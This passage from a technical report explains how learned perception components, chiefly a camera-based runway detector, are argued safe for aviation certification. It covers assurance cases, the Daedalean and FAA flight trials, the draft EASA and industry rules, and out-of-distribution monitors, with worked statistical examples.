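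Engineers can test extrapolation by calibrating the simulator on recordings made at visibilities of 5 to 10 km, then using it to predict the network's results at 3 to 4 km. If the prediction fails, they have no reason to trust the simulator in rarer conditions. If it succeeds, they have some support for using the simulator at slightly lower visibilities, but not for a different kind of condition, such as a wet runway that reflects the sky. A second, independently built simulator may also expose errors, but not those in a haze formula that both simulators use.

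## Certification projects and rules: how the evidence is combined

An authority decides whether an aircraft may fly with the system installed, so the applicant has to explain how all the separate results, such as test scores and simulations, support that one decision. Applicants usually do this with an assurance case, which consists of claims (statements that can be true or false), evidence that bears on them, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough. When the top claim is about safety, engineers often call it a safety case.

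### An assurance case for the runway detector

Suppose the top claim is that the landing aid shows misleading guidance on fewer than one approach in 100,000 within its ODD. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones that somebody can check.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD lists every condition that matters | Expert review, weather and airport records | Parameters nobody thought of |
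| The data cover the ODD and the labels are right | Bin counts, comparison of proportions, second labelling | Whether the network learned from them |
| The network works on new approaches in normal conditions | One evaluation on reserved runways | Rare conditions |
| It works in haze, with a low sun and in both together | Severity curves, recorded bad weather, simulated searches | Whether simulated haze resembles real haze |
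| Small disturbances hardly move the corners | Noise tests, proofs around sample images | Whether the undisturbed answer was right |
| The system withholds guidance when the camera fails or the network is wrong | Injected sensor failures, tests of the monitor | Failures nobody injected |
| The on-board version behaves like the tested one | Comparison of both on the same images | Errors that both share |
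| Service resembles what the developers assumed | Records after approval | Everything before the first flights |

A strong result for one claim can't replace missing evidence for another. Another 10,000 clear-day approaches don't support the claim about haze. The uncertainty also accumulates across claims. If each of the eight claims holds with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 8 × 5%, or 40%. Reaching 95% confidence in all eight together would require about 99.4% in each. Several of the claims have no such figure. Nobody can calculate, for example, how sure to be that the ODD lists every condition that matters. Reviewers therefore look for reasons why a claim might be false even though its evidence is sound. If the ODD omitted wet runways that reflect the sky, that would undermine the first claim, along with the coverage figure and the choice of test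 images that depend on it.

The argument also has to connect the network's measured performance to the top claim:

P(misleading guidance) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the network is wrong)

If the network is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of those errors, misleading guidance appears on one approach in 100,000. Showing the network's error rate takes about 3,000 approaches without an error, and showing the monitor's miss rate takes about 300 network errors, all of them caught. It would take about 300,000 approaches for that many errors to occur naturally, so testers have to provoke them with haze, glare and damaged lenses, and then argue that provoked errors resemble natural ones. They can't use the monitor's average miss rate over all inputs, because a monitor that uses the same hazy lens might miss half of the network's errors, which would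 put misleading guidance on one approach in 2,000.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) provides patterns for such arguments. It covers safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, in that order.

### The FAA's exercise at the highest level

Aviation authorities grade equipment by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), presents a safety argument for a hypothetical level A system. After touchdown, three cameras capture images of the runway. For each camera, a filter rejects unsuitable images and a small network estimates the aircraft's heading and distance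 from the centre line. A flight management computer combines the three estimates and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

The argument has to establish three properties. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want from the system. Correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the system beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect.

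Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements and identify those that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues instead ask engineers to list every way the component could contribute to an accident, and to assign each one a countermeasure in the component or in the equipment that uses its output. They concede that such a list is hard to prove complete.

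One countermeasure requires the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. That rule seems weak, because the computer announces nothing if two networks make the same mistake and the third is right. Networks that learned from the same images might well make the same mistake on a wet runway. Ten cycles may also be too long. If a cycle lasted one second, which was the interval between training images, an aircraft rolling at 50 m/s would travel 500 metres before the announcement.

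The network came from earlier research and was trained on 179,327 images of one simulated runway. On test images from the same runway, its squared error was 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. A version trained only on afternoon images had an error of 68.9 at night. The argument doesn't determine whether 15.7 is acceptable. Paul and colleagues let engineers choose how to support each premise, so their argument is a template that still needs evidence and acceptance thresholds.

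### The CoDANN projects and the Florida flights

EASA ran two projects with Daedalean, called CoDANN, between 2019 and 2021, before it issued its guidance. The first, on visual landing, produced the W-shaped process. The second, on detecting other aircraft, covered moving a trained network to the on-board computer and combining its outputs with ordinary tracking software. Both informed what EASA now asks applicants for, but neither was an approval. Cima and colleagues state that their report creates no expectation about any future certification.

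The FAA then ran a year-long study of Daedalean's landing system that included flights. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing. One network finds the runway in the image. A second takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the runway and estimates six geometric values, which ordinary software uses to calculate the aircraft's position.

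The declared limits included visibility of at least 4 km, a sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, and a hard runway with visible markings. The system was meant to give guidance from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) before the runway. On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff taking part, the team deliberately flew beyond some of these limits.

| Runway | Conditions | Result |
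|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10, in the training data | Clear day, two approaches with sharp turns | Good guidance, but it lost the runway for a few seconds in the turns |
| Vero Beach 12L, new to the network | Clear day | Good on two approaches, no guidance on two |
| Vero Beach 12R, new to the network | Sun in the picture, severe glare | Good, though distance and height were slightly too low |
| Sebastian 23, two training approaches | Falling light, until after sunset | Guidance began at 1.4 nautical miles and later at shorter distances, always above 1 |
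| Melbourne, final landing | Low light, well outside the limits | Network found no runway |

The good results on new runways and in glare are encouraging but come from only eighteen approaches. Even eighteen flawless approaches would show only that the failure rate is below about 15%, at 95% confidence. The reference was a GPS receiver with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so some of the measured error may have come from the receiver. FAA pilots also noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its pictures darker than the pilots' view, so more training images might not have helped much.

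The system reported low distances in glare because its database had a slightly wrong width for the runway, not because of the glare. A test of the network alone could not have found this error. The system needs the database because a single camera can't distinguish a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, every distance comes out 6% short. At 1,850 metres on a 3-degree descent, the system would report 1,734 metres and a height of 91 metres instead of 97. The descent angle would still be right, because both errors are in the same proportion.

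Balduzzi and colleagues also audited the training and validation data. They divided each of three position parameters into ten ranges, giving 1,000 combinations, and found images for about 700 of them. Most of the empty combinations were situations too dangerous to fly just to take photographs, such as a steep approach far off to one side. Desert surroundings, runways wider than 50 metres and unfavourable weather were also missing or scarce, and the team judged the data not complete enough. The study is good evidence that such a system can work and that the W-shaped process can be carried out, but it was not intended to support an approval and would not have done so.

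### Waiting for a first airborne approval

PilotEye, Daedalean's camera system for spotting other aircraft, has been the nearest candidate. According to AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025), Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne were working in 2021 on an FAA supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that level C was the target for both PilotEye and its helicopter version, and that the FAA and EASA were reviewing them concurrently.

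The expected date of the first certification has moved several times. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, put it in early 2025. The head of EASA's AI programme later said a traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be certified first. In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

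EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that developers were exploring AI to assist aircrews, but named no approved system. So there is apparently still no public example of the evidence an authority has accepted for a learned component on board. The applicant, Daedalean, has described its method only in outline. Its chief executive told Scerri that the company trains the model on one data set, verifies it on a separate one and then locks it. A fair test requires this, but the amount of data and the pass mark are not public.

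There is an approval for software used on the ground. SeeTrue (2026) announced in January that its software for finding prohibited items in baggage scans had passed the full testing of the European Civil Aviation Conference. The certificate covers use with two named scanner models, a narrow ODD. Evidence is also easier to collect here, because testers can repeatedly scan bags with a knife inside. The certified use includes showing staff only the images that raise an alarm, so an item the software misses may pass without anyone looking. The miss rate is therefore very important, but the company's announcement does not give it.

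### What the rules ask for

EASA's general rules are still a proposal. It published NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that the responses were still pending. A second proposal would add the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The rules EASA intends to amend include those on air traffic management, aerodromes and crew licensing. A proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, dated 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that run with little or no human intervention.

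The matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December, with worked use cases to follow in mid-2027.

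Carmakers already have ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which adds guidance for AI-based components. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for data in Article 10 and for accuracy and robustness in Article 15.

| Document | Data | Normal conditions | Adverse conditions and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's framework | Controlled selection and labelling, representative of operation | An appropriate level of performance, evidence of generalisation | Robustness, with evidence from abnormal and edge cases |
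| ED-324/ARP6983, draft | Requirements derived from the ODD | Verification against the model's requirements | Verification of robustness within the ODD |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data set requirements, then verification and validation of the data | Measures that the developer derives from safety requirements | Analysis of what could cause unsafe outputs |
| ISO 21448 | Scenarios and driving data | Tests of known scenarios | Search for conditions that trigger hazards, including unknown ones |
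| AMLAS | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Performance on separate verification data | Robustness across the operating environment |
| AI Act | Relevant, "sufficiently representative", as complete and free of errors as possible | An "appropriate" accuracy, stated in the instructions | "As resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through backups |

None of them gives a minimum coverage ratio, a number of foggy images or a pass mark for haze. This is reasonable because a network that reads taxiway signs for a pilot and one that steers an aircraft need different error rates. Aviation does have numerical limits for the whole system. On large aircraft, the limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and major failures must be rarer than about one in 100,000. Applicants have to work back from these limits to a requirement for the network, as in the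 sketch above. Two applicants could reach very different pass marks for the same detector if they make different assumptions about the monitor.

The AI Act is even vaguer, because "as possible" makes the requirement depend on effort. Suppose a developer spends two winters looking for haze and collects 40 usable images. That may be as complete as possible, but even if the model makes no errors on them, 40 images show only that the failure rate in haze is below about 7%. A rule based on risk would require the applicant to find more evidence or remove haze from the ODD.

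The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the Act's duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For aircraft, cars and trains, lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements. The developer of a runway detector would therefore meet Articles 10 and 15 through EASA's rules.

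ISO 21448 is the most direct about situations that nobody has listed. It asks developers to reduce the share of unknown hazardous scenarios, which sounds impossible to measure. One statistical tool that can help is the Good–Turing estimate:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a team records 5,000 approaches and 15 unusual conditions turn up only once each, about 0.3% of further approaches will bring a condition it has never seen. The estimate says nothing about how dangerous those conditions are, and it holds only if future approaches resemble the recorded ones.

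The FAA has not settled the matter either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a report on verification methods, acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify AI and machine learning components with confidence.

### Narrowing the domain and lowering the stakes

When evidence for a condition is missing, the simplest remedy is to exclude the condition. A developer whose severity curve supports 4 km of visibility but not 3 km can declare a minimum of 4 km, as Daedalean did in Florida. Exclusions make the system less useful. In Florida in spring, the requirement that the sun be at least 5 degrees above the horizon removes about 25 minutes at each end of the day. At 60 degrees north in midwinter, where the sun barely rises above 6 degrees, it leaves less than three hours of operation a day. Pilots would also have no guidance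 when the sun is in their eyes, which may be when they want it most.

A written limit works only if somebody enforces it. A limit on sun height is easy to enforce because a computer can calculate the height from the time and position. A visibility limit is harder to enforce because an airport's report describes the air near the ground at the airport and may be half an hour old. A camera-based check can also fail, as Tesla's late or missing warnings showed.

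The applicant can also use the component for a less critical function. In the FAA study, the guidance and monitoring functions used the same network in both cases but needed level C when a pilot flew the aircraft and level A when the system landed by itself. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating a failure rate of one in 100,000 flight hours takes 300,000 hours, a ten-thousandth of the hours needed for one in a billion. This is the main reason the first applications for approval concern systems that assist a pilot.

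The lower level assumes that the pilot notices errors. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who has watched 500 correct approaches may stop comparing the display with the view outside. Testing pilots with a display that is sometimes wrong would show how often they notice.

A conventional backup helps when it doesn't share the network's weaknesses. For the autonomous version, Balduzzi and colleagues rated a false alarm from the monitor as minor because the aircraft could switch to another landing method. They rated complete loss of the monitor as catastrophic because undetected wrong guidance could fly the aircraft into the ground. They called for an independent check using other sensors. The minor rating depends on the other landing method being available, and it may not be if the vision system is itself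 the backup.

### Monitors for the ODD and for unfamiliar inputs

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the declared limits, for example the sun's height with a limit of 5 degrees. It can't check a parameter that nobody declared. An out-of-distribution detector examines the image, or the network's response to it, for signs that the image differs from the training data. It may therefore flag the pale runway in desert dust, which an ODD monitor would accept.

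One common method uses several networks trained from different starting weights. Each gives an estimate *μ* and its own uncertainty *σ*. For *M* networks with an average estimate *m*, the combined uncertainty is

*σ*²total = (1/*M*) Σ *σ*ᵢ² + (1/*M*) Σ (*μ*ᵢ − *m*)²

The first term reflects blur and noise in the image, and the second reflects disagreement between the networks. Suppose three networks estimate an angle and each reports an uncertainty of 0.3 degrees. If their estimates are 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 degrees, the total uncertainty is 0.31 degrees. If they are 7, 10 and 14 degrees, it is 2.9 degrees, and the system can withhold its answer. The method fails when all the networks have learned the same mistake, because their estimates then agree.

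Balduzzi and colleagues checked such uncertainties against actual errors. The combined uncertainties were too large on average, so a system that relied on them would withhold some good answers. This would reduce its usefulness more than its safety. The errors also departed from the expected bell curve, mainly at the extremes. This is more concerning because the extreme errors determine how often a dangerously wrong answer looks trustworthy.

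The Florida flights provide little evidence about monitoring. The out-of-distribution detector was switched off because it wasn't finished. In a separate evaluation, it missed some unfamiliar images. The uncertainty check was running, though. On two approaches to Vero Beach 12L, a parallel runway came into view first and the system couldn't determine which runway was correct. Both times, its uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance. Two successes in two cases are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses up to 78% of such cases. Between airports, the system also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

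When unfamiliar images are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 approaches contain unfamiliar images, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% are correct, and pilots may learn to ignore the alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the correct ones.

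### Familiar images and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would leave many errors in place, because a network can also be wrong about familiar images. Suppose that in the same 100,000 approaches, the network fails on 30 of the 100 with unfamiliar images and on 0.1% of the rest, or about 100 more. The detector would prevent 30 of the 130 failures, but it would also withhold guidance on 70 approaches that the network would have handled correctly.

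In the Florida flights, the network performed well even in glare at Vero Beach 12R, a runway it had never seen. A detector that rejected every new runway would have removed useful guidance. A wrong runway width in the database also affected these approaches, and no inspection of the images could have revealed it.

Paul and colleagues note that their filter keeps out images unlike the training data, but that the network may still give a wrong answer to an ordinary image it hasn't seen before, and usually nothing in the training data can show that the answer is wrong. They conclude that other equipment may have to catch such errors. For a runway detector, the geometric check on the corners or a comparison with satellite navigation could do this. The comparison could have exposed the wrong width if the difference was larger than the receiver's error. With an uncertainty of 10 metres, it would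 clearly show the example's 116-metre shortfall at 1,850 metres, but not the 6-metre error in height.
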